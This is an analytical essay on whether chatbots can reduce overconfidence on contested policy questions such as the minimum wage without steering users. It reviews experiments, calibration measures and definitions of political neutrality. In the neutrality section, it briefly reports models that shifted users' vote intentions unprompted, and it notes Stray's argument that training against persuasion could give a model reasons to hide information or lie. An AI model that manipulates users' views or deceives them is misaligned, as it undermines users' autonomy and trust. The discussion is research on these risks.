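# Can conversational AI reduce overconfidence on contested policy questions without steering conclusions?

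## The question and the experiments that bear on it

Conversational AI, commonly called a chatbot, is software that answers people in ordinary language and takes account of the conversation so far. People sometimes use chatbots to talk about politics. Overconfidence is being more certain than one's knowledge or record of being right justifies. The question is whether discussing a policy with a chatbot can reduce a person's overconfidence without pushing them towards one side.

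Suppose a user is sure that raising the federal minimum wage will destroy jobs and says so to a chatbot. The chatbot could agree, perhaps adding a reason the user had not thought of. It could argue back with studies that found little or no job loss, or set out the case on both sides. It could also offer no opinion and ask how the increase would lead to job losses, including which employers would cut staff, how soon, and why they would do that instead of raising prices or accepting lower profits. In any of these conversations, the user's certainty and position can change separately. The user might still oppose the increase but be less sure about the job losses, or might switch sides and be exactly as sure as before.

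To judge whether the user is too sure, we can compare the user's belief with estimates from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic estimates for the US Congress. In 2019 the CBO studied raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour by 2025. Its median estimate, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2019) reported, was that 1.3 million people who would otherwise have jobs would be out of work in an average week. The likely range ran from "about zero" to 3.7 million. The user's belief therefore agrees in direction with the central estimate, but the economists also thought it quite possible that almost no jobs would be lost. The CBO's *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, an interactive tool last updated in January 2024, gives two main reasons for the uncertainty: nobody knows how fast wages would grow without the policy or how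 strongly employers would respond to it. Many studies have found little or no effect on employment, and many others have found a substantial one. The CBO judges that the tool's "range of likely outcomes" has only a two-thirds chance of containing the true effect.

A contested policy question is a disputed question that mixes factual forecasts with value judgments. For a minimum wage rise, the forecasts include how many jobs would be lost and in what pattern. According to the CBO tool, a small group might stay out of work indefinitely, or a large group might move in and out of jobs while earning more in the weeks they work. By the same estimates, a rise would generally reduce both the number of people in poverty and average family income. Two people who accept both forecasts can still disagree about whether to raise the wage, because they may weigh those effects differently. Evidence can show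 that someone is too sure of a forecast, but it cannot show in the same way that someone cares too much about poverty, so it matters which kind of overconfidence a conversation is supposed to reduce.

### One model, many roles

A modern chatbot runs on a large language model. Its developers adjust billions of numerical settings until the model can predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. They then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. This training gives the model default habits, but a company or a researcher can change much of its behaviour with a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A researcher can use one to make the model argue for a minimum wage rise, for example, or only ask questions.

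Ordinary chatbots have system prompts too. *System prompts*, a page by Claude's developer, Anthropic, states that the company's web, desktop and mobile apps begin every conversation with one that encourages, among other things, factual and objective discussion. Updates to that prompt do not apply when other developers build on the model through its programming interface, so the same model can behave differently in two products. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a ranking of instructions by authority, in which the model should follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. Whether a user can persuade a questioning chatbot to give its opinion therefore depends partly on the authority of the instruction to withhold it.

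In an experiment reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Li, Qian and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT prompted Gemma, a general-purpose open model, to act as a non-directive chatbot that asks questions and does not argue for any conclusion. The system prompt contains the text of the policy and the user's rating of it from 1 to 7. It directs the model to help users state their view, separate what they know from what they assume, and work out how an opponent might reason. Suggested questions include "How would this work in practice?" The model may raise one competing consideration but not a string of objections, which might make users defensive. It must not praise or criticise the user's stance or try to make the user less extreme. Replies run to two or three sentences. In another part of the study, the researchers used Gemma with a different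 prompt to score the quality of group discussions.

An instruction of this kind describes what the designers wanted, but the model may not follow it. Even a model that follows it fully may influence users through which questions it asks. Experimenters can at least publish the prompt, while users of commercial chatbots often know less about the instructions. The software developer Simon Willison examined the prompt that Anthropic publishes for Claude and concluded that crucial portions of the full instructions remain unpublished.

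### How many people talk politics with chatbots

About half of US adults use chatbots for some purpose, but far fewer use them for elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in October 2026, in which 8% were using chatbots to find information about that year's midterms. Among those users, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, from the news site Fingerlakes1.com (2026). This group had only 427 respondents, so the margin of error for those shares is plus or minus 5.7 percentage points.

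Other surveys used different questions and found somewhat different figures. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that 13% of eligible voters asked chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year across the countries it covers, and that the most common use was asking a follow-up question.

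These are self-reports. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, looked instead at 4.3 million conversations in three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them. Most of those users wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and only a small minority stated an opinion. The collections are not a representative sample, since they come from people who agreed to data collection, tried out a model-comparison site or chose to share a link. Still, they suggest that users don't typically open by announcing a firm view on an issue like the minimum wage. Experiments usually create that situation by asking people for their stance and then putting them in a conversation about it.

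### Reading the experiments

If people who had talked with a questioning chatbot were less certain than people who had not, the chatbot might have reduced their certainty, or people who already had doubts might have been more likely to try it. Randomly assigning people to conversations deals with this problem because it makes the groups alike on average at the start, even in ways the researchers did not measure. A later difference larger than chance would produce is then evidence that the conversation caused it.

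The protection weakens if people drop out. If very certain participants find the questions irritating and leave, the group's average certainty falls even if no one has become less certain. Li and colleagues recruited 1,465 people, ended with 1,173 in complete discussion groups, and found that the dropout rate did not differ among their conditions. That is reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have left each condition.

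An experiment's result depends heavily on what the comparison group does. In a control conversation, participants talk with a chatbot about something unrelated, which holds constant the time spent and the experience of chatting. Li and colleagues used two other comparisons. Some participants watched an irrelevant seven-minute video, and others spent seven minutes writing answers to three fixed questions that covered the same material as the chatbot's prompt. Comparing the chatbot with the video gives the effect of the whole exercise, including the effect of thinking about the policy. Comparing it with the written questions comes closer to measuring what the conversation itself adds. The second comparison is more useful for deciding whether to use a chatbot, because a printed worksheet is much cheaper.

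Most studies ask participants for ratings before and after they use a chatbot. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations on subjects such as crime and unemployment in the United States and India, measured participants' knowledge of an issue and their confidence in understanding it before and after the conversation. People may answer differently the second time for reasons unrelated to the conversation, and a randomly assigned comparison group shows how much of that to expect. The UK AISI experiment built a comparison into each person's session. Its 2,858 participants rated claims on four political issues from 1 to 7, researched two of the issues, chosen at random, with a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the claims again. The other two issues showed how much ratings changed without research. Because some of the claims were true and others false, the researchers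 could also see whether beliefs moved towards the truth, which ratings of support for a policy cannot show.

Asking people how sure they are before a chatbot conversation may itself set them thinking. Li and colleagues worried about this, so they asked only for participants' stance beforehand and asked about certainty afterwards. Because participants were randomly assigned, the groups' later answers can be compared with each other, but nobody can say how much any one participant's certainty changed.

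Results come in several units. If the share of people calling themselves "very sure" goes from 60% to 45%, it has fallen by 15 percentage points, which is also a fall of 25 per cent. Many studies use rating scales instead, and a drop of five points means little until one knows how widely the ratings vary. The standard deviation measures that spread. In a bell-shaped distribution about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. Cohen's *d* expresses the difference between two groups in these units:

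*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s*

Here *M*₁ is the average in the chatbot group, *M*₀ is the average in the comparison group, and *s* is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread within the two groups. For example, if certainty on a scale from 0 to 100 averages 70 after the chatbot and 75 in the comparison group, with a standard deviation of 20, then *d* is −5/20, or −0.25. If the ratings are bell-shaped, about 60% of the chatbot group would be less sure than the average person in the comparison group, compared with 50% if the conversation had no effect. Researchers often call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these are rough conventions. The same five-point drop would give a *d* of −0.5 if the standard deviation were 10.

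Detecting small effects requires large samples. Li and colleagues calculated that with 391 groups of three they had a better than 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.30 on their main outcome, the quality of group discussion. An experiment of that size could easily miss an effect of 0.1, so a finding of "no significant difference" would not rule out an effect that small.

The last thing to look for is preregistration, in which researchers file their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before they see the data. At a common threshold for statistical significance, about one test in twenty gives a positive result when there is no real effect, so a team that measures twenty things and reports whichever one passes will probably find one even if none of the effects are real. Researchers commit to confirmatory tests in advance and use exploratory tests to find ideas worth testing later.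 Li and colleagues treated three comparisons of discussion quality as confirmatory and corrected them for multiple testing. Participants' certainty was not among the three, so any finding about it deserves less weight than the study's main result, even though certainty is the outcome that matters most here.

### The case for "yes"

The argument that conversational AI can do this job has four premises:

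1. Many people are more certain of their policy views than they should be.
2. Conversation with a language model can lower that certainty.
3. It can do so without favouring a conclusion.
4. Done at scale, it does not make people's views alike.

The following sections test these premises against the experiments. Each can fail while the others hold. If the first is false, there is no overconfidence to correct, and a chatbot that made people doubt well-founded beliefs would do harm. In the second, "that certainty" means only the unwarranted part, so a general drop in confidence is not enough to satisfy it. If a conversation makes everyone ten points less sure, including a labour economist with good grounds for confidence, the average falls, but people's confidence may match their knowledge no better than before.

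The second and third premises are also in tension. Arguing hard for the other side may be the quickest way to make the minimum wage user less sure, but it plainly favours a conclusion. Asking questions seems safer, but a chatbot that asks only about job losses and never about poverty challenges only half of the user's thinking. How much of this a neutral chatbot may do depends on which of several definitions of neutrality applies.

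The fourth premise does not follow from the third. A chatbot could favour neither side in any conversation and still give millions of people the same few considerations in the same order. Supporters and opponents of the increase could then come to reason alike while still disagreeing. Researchers cannot detect this from averages, so they have to compare the variety of views and reasons across a whole group of users with the variety in a group that had no such conversations.

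## What overconfidence means on a policy question

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that researchers had been calling by the same name. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes he got five of ten quiz questions right when he got three. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high against others, like a student who guesses that she had the best score in the class when half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. To measure it, researchers typically ask people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains the true figure. These ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

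The minimum wage user could make any of these errors. They might expect to score eight out of ten on a quiz about wages and jobs but score five, or wrongly think they understand the subject better than most voters. Or they might be 90% sure that a $15 minimum would eliminate between 2 and 3 million jobs, although the CBO's likely range in 2019 was about zero to 3.7 million. This last error, overprecision, matters most here because it concerns how sure people are of a belief about the world.

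The errors can also run in opposite directions. On hard tests people tend to overestimate their own scores while believing they did worse than others, and on easy tests the reverse happens. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming vanity. Someone who has just finished a quiz has only a rough impression of how it went, so a sensible estimate blends that impression with what the person expected beforehand:

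estimate = *α* × *m* + (1 − *α*) × *y*

Here *m* is the score the person expected before the quiz, *y* is their impression afterwards, and *α* is a weight between zero and one. Suppose everyone expected 5 out of 10, has an accurate impression afterwards, and gives the two equal weight. A person who scored 3 will estimate 4 and look overconfident, while a person who scored 8 will estimate 6.5 and look underconfident. A study can therefore find that the people who know least overrate themselves most, even when everyone reasons in the same way.

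### Certainty and extremity

Certainty is how sure a person is, and extremity is how far their stance lies from the midpoint of the scale. The two often go together, but not always. *The association between political orientation and political knowledge in 45 nations* points out that someone can support a left-wing policy like nationalizing the economy "with low conviction". A person who is quite sure that the minimum wage should rise by two dollars and no more is certain but moderate.

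Attitude strength is a broader idea that covers both how much an issue matters to someone and how firmly they hold their view. Strong attitudes are less stable than one might expect. *Measuring Misperceptions?* (Graham, 2023) cites a 1974–75 survey that asked people the same question, with two possible answers, on two occasions. About 75% of those who considered the issue highly important gave the same answer both times, compared with 65% of those who considered it less important.

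Perceived understanding is a separate rating of how well people think they understand how a policy works. An economist may understand the labour market well and for that reason be unsure what a wage rise would do. Other people rate their understanding highly until they try to explain the mechanism, a tendency known as the illusion of explanatory depth.

Many surveys ask people to show how much they agree with a statement by giving a single number from 0 to 100. On a factual claim, researchers can separate that number into a best guess and a level of certainty. Graham treats a belief as a probability *p* that the claim is true. The person's best guess is "true" if *p* is above 0.5, and their certainty is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. People at 0.1 and 0.9 therefore make opposite guesses with equal certainty.

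A rating of support for a policy does not show how certain someone is. If a user moves from 10 to 30 on "Congress should raise the minimum wage", they may oppose it less strongly, or just as strongly but with more doubt. An answer of 50 could come from somebody who has no idea, somebody torn between good arguments, or somebody firmly in favour of a compromise. So a shift towards 50 after a chatbot conversation does not by itself show that anyone became less certain. Researchers need a separate question about certainty, like the one Li and colleagues asked after the conversations in their study.

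### Calibration and the Brier score

A person is well calibrated if the claims they hold at 90% prove true nine times in ten, those they hold at 60% six times in ten, and so on. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be the case:

*B* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

*N* is the number of claims, *pᵢ* is the probability the person gave to claim *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if that claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

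If someone is 90% confident in each of ten claims and six are true, the squared error is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, for each true claim and 0.9², or 0.81, for each false one. The average is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% throughout. Holding all ten at 60% would have scored 0.24. If nine of the ten claims are true instead, 90% confidence scores 0.09, and dropping to 60% doubles that to 0.18.

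A chatbot that lowers everyone's confidence from 90% to 60% therefore helps the first person and harms the second. In a group with equal numbers of each, the average score stays at 0.21. Lowering confidence only to 75% would improve the average to about 0.19, but the well-calibrated half would still score worse than before.

There is a limit to what any cut in confidence can do, even for the overconfident. When someone gives every claim the same probability *p*, and a share *f* of the claims are true, the Brier score equals

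(*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*)

The first term is miscalibration, which disappears when the person's confidence matches their record. The second term does not depend on confidence. With six true claims in ten it is 0.24, so someone who gives every claim 60% scores barely better than someone who gives every claim 50%. Becoming less certain cannot bring the score below 0.24. To do that, the person has to learn which claims are true. Someone who puts the six true claims at 90% and the four false ones at 10% scores 0.01.

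### When no outcome will settle the matter

Calibration is measured by comparing stated confidence with outcomes, and few policy questions have outcomes that can be checked. The easiest case is a forecast of an official statistic. If the user gives a 90% chance that unemployment will be above 5% next December, the published figure will show whether they were right. One miss is weak evidence of overconfidence, since a well-calibrated person who says 90% is wrong one time in ten, but a few dozen such forecasts would reveal any pattern of overconfidence.

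The claim that a minimum wage rise destroys jobs is harder to check, because checking it means comparing employment after the rise with what employment would have been without it, and nobody can observe both. Congress never passed the increase that the CBO studied in 2019, so nobody will be able to check the CBO's estimate of 1.3 million lost jobs against an actual count.

A pure value judgment cannot be scored for accuracy. Suppose the user thinks it is worse to put one person out of work than to leave ten on low pay. No event could prove this true or false, and someone who says they are "100% sure" of it may only be expressing how much they care. People do not always notice whether they are making a factual claim or a value judgment. Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, found that as Americans' views of the parties grow more polarized, partisans increasingly see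 their own side as holding facts and the other side as holding opinions. A conversation that helped users tell factual claims from value judgments would be useful even if they cared just as much afterwards.

People can still be wrong about how settled their values are. A user who is certain that government should never interfere in employment contracts may realize that they approve of legal limits on children's working hours. They were too sure that they would hold to their principle in cases they had not considered.

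Stated confidence alone doesn't show whether someone is overconfident. A labour economist who says she is 90% sure and is right nine times in ten sounds just like an amateur who says the same and is right less often. Their track records would distinguish them, but a chatbot normally has neither record when the conversation starts. Asking for reasons may help if the economist can give good ones and the amateur cannot, but some people argue fluently for wrong conclusions.

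On some questions the evidence is lopsided. *Overconfidence in Political Behavior* (Ortoleva and Snowberg, 2015) cites figures showing that in 2013, 97% of climate scientists believed that human activity causes global warming, against 41% in a survey of the American public. Someone who is 95% sure that humans are responsible is not overconfident, and a conversation that brought them down to 70% would do harm. Someone who is 95% sure that humans are not responsible is badly overconfident, but fully correcting this would bring their confidence below 50% and so reverse their belief. Fully correcting overconfidence on such a question therefore means changing some people's conclusions. Whether that counts as steering depends on how steering is defined.

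What, then, can "unwarranted" mean when no outcome is coming? Ortoleva and Snowberg offer an answer that depends on a person's evidence. They define overconfidence as the difference between how confident a citizen is and how confident she would be if she understood how much her experiences really tell her. Their example is a woman who judges the national economy by how many of her neighbours are out of work. If the neighbours lost their jobs for unrelated reasons, each is a separate piece of evidence. If one factory closed, they amount to little more than one piece. In the model, *n* experiences with correlation *ρ* are worth

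*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent observations. Ten unemployed neighbours with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8. A woman who takes them to be unrelated sets *ρ* at zero and believes she has ten. She is too sure whatever the true state of the economy, and one can see this without looking up the national figure. The minimum wage user makes the same mistake if they read about a study in a newspaper, hear about it from a friend, and count it as two studies.

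This definition works for overconfidence about a policy's effects, but someone has to judge what the evidence supports, and economists disagree about that for the minimum wage. It is therefore safest to apply the definition only to clear cases. For example, a user who rules out small job losses is more certain than the CBO's reading of the research justifies, but a user who thinks large losses are somewhat more likely than the CBO does may be weighing the studies differently.

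Another way to check for overconfidence is to ask the same question again later. In Graham's surveys, people who were 100% certain of a correct answer gave it an average probability of about 0.95 in a follow-up, while those who were 100% certain of an incorrect answer gave it only about 0.75. Graham concludes that most of the second group had no firm belief and had made a "miseducated" guess, reasoning on the spot from mistaken considerations. Asking again could also reveal overconfidence in value judgments, since a person whose certainty disappears within weeks was surer than they had reason to be. But stable certainty doesn't rule out overconfidence, because a dogmatist can give the same answer every time and still be wrong.

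Some apparent overconfidence also comes from the way people use the certainty scale. Graham tested a 60-to-90-second exercise in which people read about a hypothetical person estimating the price of gas and learned which certainty level suited that person's knowledge. The exercise increased the stability of measured false beliefs over time by about 40%. A chatbot that lowers people's stated certainty might likewise be teaching them what "100% certain" means without changing their beliefs.

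### Are people overconfident about politics?

The first premise is that many people are too certain of their policy views. The usual evidence for it is the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject greatly overrate their knowledge of it. *People with less political knowledge think they know a lot about politics* (Dolan, 2018) describes research that found this pattern in politics and found it was stronger when people had their party loyalties in mind. In a later study recounted in Social Science Space, about 70% of 1,209 people were overconfident after a quiz on matters such as which party controlled the House of Representatives. These overconfident people also read warnings about political falsehoods and could report their content, but did not change their attitudes. If this holds more widely, the most overconfident people may be the hardest to help.

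Fulton and colleagues measured overconfidence more carefully. They gave 216 US adults a test of 60 political questions, asking for predictions beforehand and for confidence in each answer afterwards (Dolan, 2026, *People with the least political knowledge tend to be the most overconfident*). On average, people were slightly to moderately overconfident, the lowest scorers most of all. But the largest group of participants was underconfident or well calibrated, and people judged their political knowledge more accurately than their general knowledge. According to the abstract, reproduced in Stewart-Williams's *The People Most Confident in Their Political Views Know the Least*, the sample came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks and was disproportionately white, male and lower-to-middle income. Stewart-Williams's headline overstates the result, because the questions concerned facts,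 such as who the Speaker of the House is, and the study did not measure how sure people were of their views.

Hall and Smith (2026), in *They Know What They Know and It Ain't Much*, found little sign of the Dunning–Kruger effect. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge*, reports that 1,985 students in an introductory politics course took a 42-question test over eleven semesters. They also rated their knowledge of American politics from 0 to 10, where 10 meant feeling able to run a presidential campaign. The average test score was about 60%, and the average self-rating was modest. About a third of the students happened to take the test before rating themselves, and they rated themselves no lower than the rest.

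The scoring makes this result weaker than it looks. Hall and Smith sorted students into fifths by test score and by self-rating, then subtracted one from the other. If both sets of fifths rank students against their classmates, the average difference must be close to zero, and it would stay the same if every student raised their self-rating by two points. This comparison can show whether weak students rank themselves too high within the class, but not whether the class as a whole is overconfident. The modest ratings are better evidence of humility, although no rating from 0 to 10 is clearly the right one for a student who scored 60%.

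Another group of students was underconfident. *Calibrating Confidence* (Jansa, Ringsmuth and Smith, 2024) surveyed 1,317 students at the start and end of a course on American government. At the start they averaged 3.7 on a quiz and 2.7 on confidence, both out of 5, and only those who got two or fewer questions right were overconfident on average. By the end, the quiz average had risen to 3.9 and the confidence average to 3.3, so for most students better calibration meant becoming more confident. The quiz and confidence scores are only loosely comparable, though. One quiz question asked what majority can override a presidential veto, while the matching confidence question asked how well students understood how laws are made. A student could know that the answer is two thirds and still rightly doubt that they understand lawmaking.

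Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what the researchers asked. Hall and Smith suggest that people overrate themselves when asked how they did on a particular test but are more humble when asked what they know in general. Difficulty probably matters too. Moore and Healy's theory predicts that people will underestimate their scores on an easy test, and the most common score on Jansa and colleagues' first quiz was four out of five. The theory also predicts that low scorers will look overconfident and high scorers underconfident even when everyone reasons well, so that pattern alone does not show that ignorance makes people arrogant. Fulton and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer. Moore and Healy warn that this method cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure that an answer is right counts as both.

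Ortoleva and Snowberg came closer to measuring the beliefs behind policy views. In a 2010 survey, about 3,000 American adults estimated current unemployment and inflation rates and those a year ahead, and said how confident they were in each estimate. The researchers removed the part of confidence that accuracy could explain and treated the rest as overconfidence. People one standard deviation higher in overconfidence were, on average, 12% to 28% of a standard deviation more ideologically extreme, depending on the analysis. This link was at least as strong as the link between extremeness and any economic variable they examined, including income.

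The result is a correlation, so it does not show that making people less overconfident would make them more moderate. The measure shows only that one person is more confident than another with similar knowledge, not that either is overconfident. The authors call this difference overconfidence because earlier psychology research found overprecision in almost everyone. They also note that all their results hold if they use plain confidence instead. The data therefore fit the claim that people with extreme views are more certain at least as well as they fit the claim that those people are too certain.

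If overconfidence is more common on one side of politics, a chatbot that corrected it accurately would affect that side more. The evidence for such a gap is mixed. Fulton and colleagues found more overconfidence among conservatives, but almost no difference between liberals and conservatives who knew a lot about politics. Ortoleva and Snowberg's *Are conservatives overconfident?* (2015) reports a similar gap in recent election years, but none in 1980 or before. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* reports that Republicans were less accurate at judging whether headlines were true, but that all groups had good insight into their own accuracy.

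These findings support a narrower first premise than people usually assume. Overprecision about numbers is widespread, and a minority of people are clearly overconfident about political facts, but most factual errors are not confident ones. In Graham's earlier study, *Self-Awareness of Political Knowledge* (2019), which asked 24 factual questions, people usually described their wrong answers as low-certainty guesses, and surer people were more often right, even about facts that were awkward for their own party. The minimum wage case requires comparing how sure people are about a particular policy's effects with the evidence, and none of these studies did that. Without that comparison, nobody knows what share of chatbot users are too sure of their policy forecasts, and so whether lowering everyone's certainty would improve calibration on balance.

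## What it would mean not to steer

When one side of a debate is more overconfident than the other, even accurate correction affects that side more. People could reasonably disagree about whether this is steering. Some would judge by what the designers intended, some by how the chatbot behaved, and some by who changed their mind.

Political philosophers have long had the same argument about governments, which many liberals think should be neutral between religions and other ideas of a good life. Gaus writes in *Liberal Neutrality* that most of these philosophers seem to know whether they are for neutrality, but "there is considerable confusion about what 'it' is". Patten, in an article also called *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), distinguishes between a state's intentions, the policy it adopts, and the effects it expects the policy to have. The first three definitions below apply these distinctions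 to chatbots. The fourth comes from the averages that experimenters report, and the fifth from the idea that people should change their minds for good reasons.

1. No intended conclusion: nobody who designed or instructed the chatbot meant it to bring users to a particular view.
2. Equal treatment: the chatbot gives each side the same help and the same scrutiny.
3. Equal effects: the holders of each view change by the same amount.
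4. No net shift: the group's average stance ends up where it would have been without the conversation.
5. Endorsable reasons: people change their minds only for reasons that they can inspect and that they still accept once they have done so.

Four cases are hard to classify under these definitions. A chatbot may accurately report lopsided evidence, such as the evidence that human activity is warming the climate, which moves users towards one conclusion. It may accurately correct everyone's confidence when one side was more overconfident than the other. It may slant its questions, for instance by making users defend the claim that a wage rise would cost jobs but never the claim that it would reduce poverty. Or it may refuse to discuss the issue. The table shows which of these count as steering.

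| Definition of not steering | Lopsided evidence | Uneven overconfidence | Slanted questions | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intended conclusion | Not steering | Not steering | Steering only if someone meant it | Steering only if someone meant it |
| Equal treatment | Not steering, if "equal" means one standard of evidence | Not steering | Steering | Not steering, if it refuses everyone |
| Equal effects | Steering | Steering | Steering if one side moves more | Not steering |
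| No net shift | Steering | Usually steering | Steering if the average moves | Not steering |
| Endorsable reasons | Not steering | Not steering | Steering if users would object to the selection | Not steering |

A good definition of not steering should allow accurate evidence and corrections but rule out slanted questions. Definitions based on equal treatment and endorsable reasons come closest, although both are harder to measure than an average.

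### Intentions and treatment

Patten objects to judging neutrality by intentions, using the example of an official church. Legislators might give one religion a special status without thinking it true, because a link with the majority's faith would make the state more legitimate to many citizens. They don't intend to promote the religion for its own sake, but the policy plainly favours it. A company could fail to be neutral in the same way if it dropped the questions about poverty because test users found them dull. Only the opponents' case would then face scrutiny, even though nobody wanted users to reach a particular conclusion.

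Models can also influence people without being asked to. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment from early 2024 by Yujin Potter and colleagues. The researchers told the models to talk about politics and include their "own subjective thoughts", but did not mention persuasion. People of all political orientations became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden.

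Intentions are also hard to observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that because officials' aims are not always visible, some philosophers judge the public justification for a policy instead. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is a published system prompt. OpenAI has said that its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". A prompt that broke this rule would be strong evidence of steering, but a prompt that followed it would be much weaker evidence that the chatbot doesn't steer.

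Equal treatment concerns what the chatbot does. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes neutrality as a property of the question and the answer together. That seems right, because a one-sided essay is a fair response to "give me the best case for a higher minimum wage" but a poor one to "should the minimum wage go up?" *NewsBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI answers about the news, includes several signs of a political lean, among them the premises an answer accepts, selective refusals, omissions and an unequal burden of proof. The slanted questions about jobs impose an unequal burden of proof, since only one side has to defend its forecast.

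The remaining difficulty is deciding what counts as equal. Stray proposes asking the people on each side. In his proposal, a chatbot should give the answer that as many people as possible on both sides would call a fair representation of their view, with the same percentage approving on each side. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), by Stray, Yang and colleagues, turns this into a formula. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two sides' approval of a response. The paper first discards any response if an alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. It then picks the remaining response with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. The first step matters because an answer that everybody hated would also have a gap of zero.

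The study tested this with 7,434 Americans, who rated AI answers on 20 issues that turn mainly on values. Answers with one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs came out best most often. Approval of these answers differed between the two sides by less than 5% on average, and was less than 10% below people's approval of answers that took their own side. So people who disagree about a policy can often agree on what a fair answer looks like. But the study measured approval rather than changes in stance, and an answer that both sides like could still shift one side's stance.

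A chatbot that refuses to discuss the minimum wage with anyone treats both sides equally, but Stray and colleagues observe that a refusal can have no slant and still win little approval. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, OpenAI went further in an earlier version of its rules, stating that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". That claim is too strong for a chatbot that refuses everyone on every political topic, but it is more plausible for one that refuses selectively, for example by discussing the poverty that a wage rise might relieve but not the jobs it might eliminate. Neither kind of refusal makes the user less overconfident.

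### Why the average can move when nobody changes sides

Suppose 100 people rate their support for the increase from 0 to 100. Sixty rate it 90 and forty rate it 20, so the average is 62. Each person then has a conversation that moves them halfway to the midpoint of 50. The supporters end up at 70 and the opponents at 35, so the average is now 56. Nobody has changed sides, and everyone has moved by the same proportion, but the average has fallen by 6 points.

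This happens whenever people move towards the midpoint by the same proportion and the average did not start there. Let *k* be the share of their distance from 50 that people keep. A stance of *x* becomes 50 + *k*(*x* − 50), and averaging over the whole group gives

new mean = 50 + *k* × (old mean − 50)

The net shift is therefore

new mean − old mean = −(1 − *k*) × (old mean − 50)

In the example, *k* is 0.5 and the old average is 12 points above the midpoint, so the shift is −6. The shift depends on the old average rather than on which side has the majority. If the sixty supporters had stood at 60 and the forty opponents at 35, the average would have been 50 and would have stayed there for any value of *k*.

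To avoid a net shift in the original example, the chatbot would have to treat the sides differently. If supporters still moved from 90 to 70, opponents would have to move from 20 to 50 to keep the average at 62. This hardly seems neutral, since supporters would keep half of their distance from the midpoint while opponents would have no stance left.

Whether effects are equal depends on the unit used to measure them. Moving everybody halfway is equal in proportion, but supporters move 20 points and opponents only 15. If everyone moved 15 points instead, the average would still fall, from 62 to 59, because there are more supporters than opponents. Researchers who want to test for equal effects should therefore choose the unit before they see the results.

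The fall in the average doesn't change the result of a simple majority vote in which everyone takes part, since the increase wins by 60 to 40 before and after. It can matter when strength of feeling counts. If each person donates a dollar for every point between their view and the midpoint, supporters' donations fall from $2,400 to $1,200 and opponents' from $1,200 to $600. Supporters still give twice as much, but their lead shrinks from $1,200 to $600. A politician who considers how strongly voters feel would also see less demand for the increase.

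The vote can even move in the opposite direction from the average stance. If people vote only when they are at least 18 points from the midpoint, everyone votes before the conversation. Afterwards, the supporters are 20 points away and still vote, but the opponents are only 15 points away and stay at home. The average stance has moved towards opposition, yet the increase now wins unanimously instead of 60–40. Anyone who worries about the political effects of a net shift therefore has to explain how stances turn into votes or money.

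A net shift of zero doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. A chatbot could raise fifty supporters' support by ten points and lower fifty opponents' support by ten, leaving the average unchanged but making everyone more extreme. Stray raises another objection to using zero persuasion as a goal. If developers trained a model by penalizing any change in people's voting intentions, the model would have an incentive to argue against changes of mind, hide crucial information or lie, because the training wouldn't distinguish between good and bad reasons for changing one's mind.

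### Predictable changes of mind

A chatbot that reliably makes people less sure may look suspicious for that reason alone. Probability theory shows why it need not be.

Take two people who are 90% sure of each of many claims about wages and jobs. One is an economist, whose claims are true nine times in ten. The other is an amateur, whose claims are true only six times in ten. For each claim they read one new study, and the studies point to the truth 80% of the time, whichever side it lies on. Both readers know how reliable the studies are and update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Their confidence in a claim becomes

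(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.97

if the study supports it, and

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

if the study contradicts it.

The studies support the economist's view 74% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Her average confidence afterwards is 0.74 × 0.97 + 0.26 × 0.69 = 0.90, which is where she began. The next study will probably support her view, but that would raise her confidence by only about 7 points, while a contrary result would lower it by about 21. The two balance out because support is more likely. This is true of any well-calibrated person who updates correctly. If she could foresee that her confidence would average 80% tomorrow, she would already have good reason to be at 80% today.

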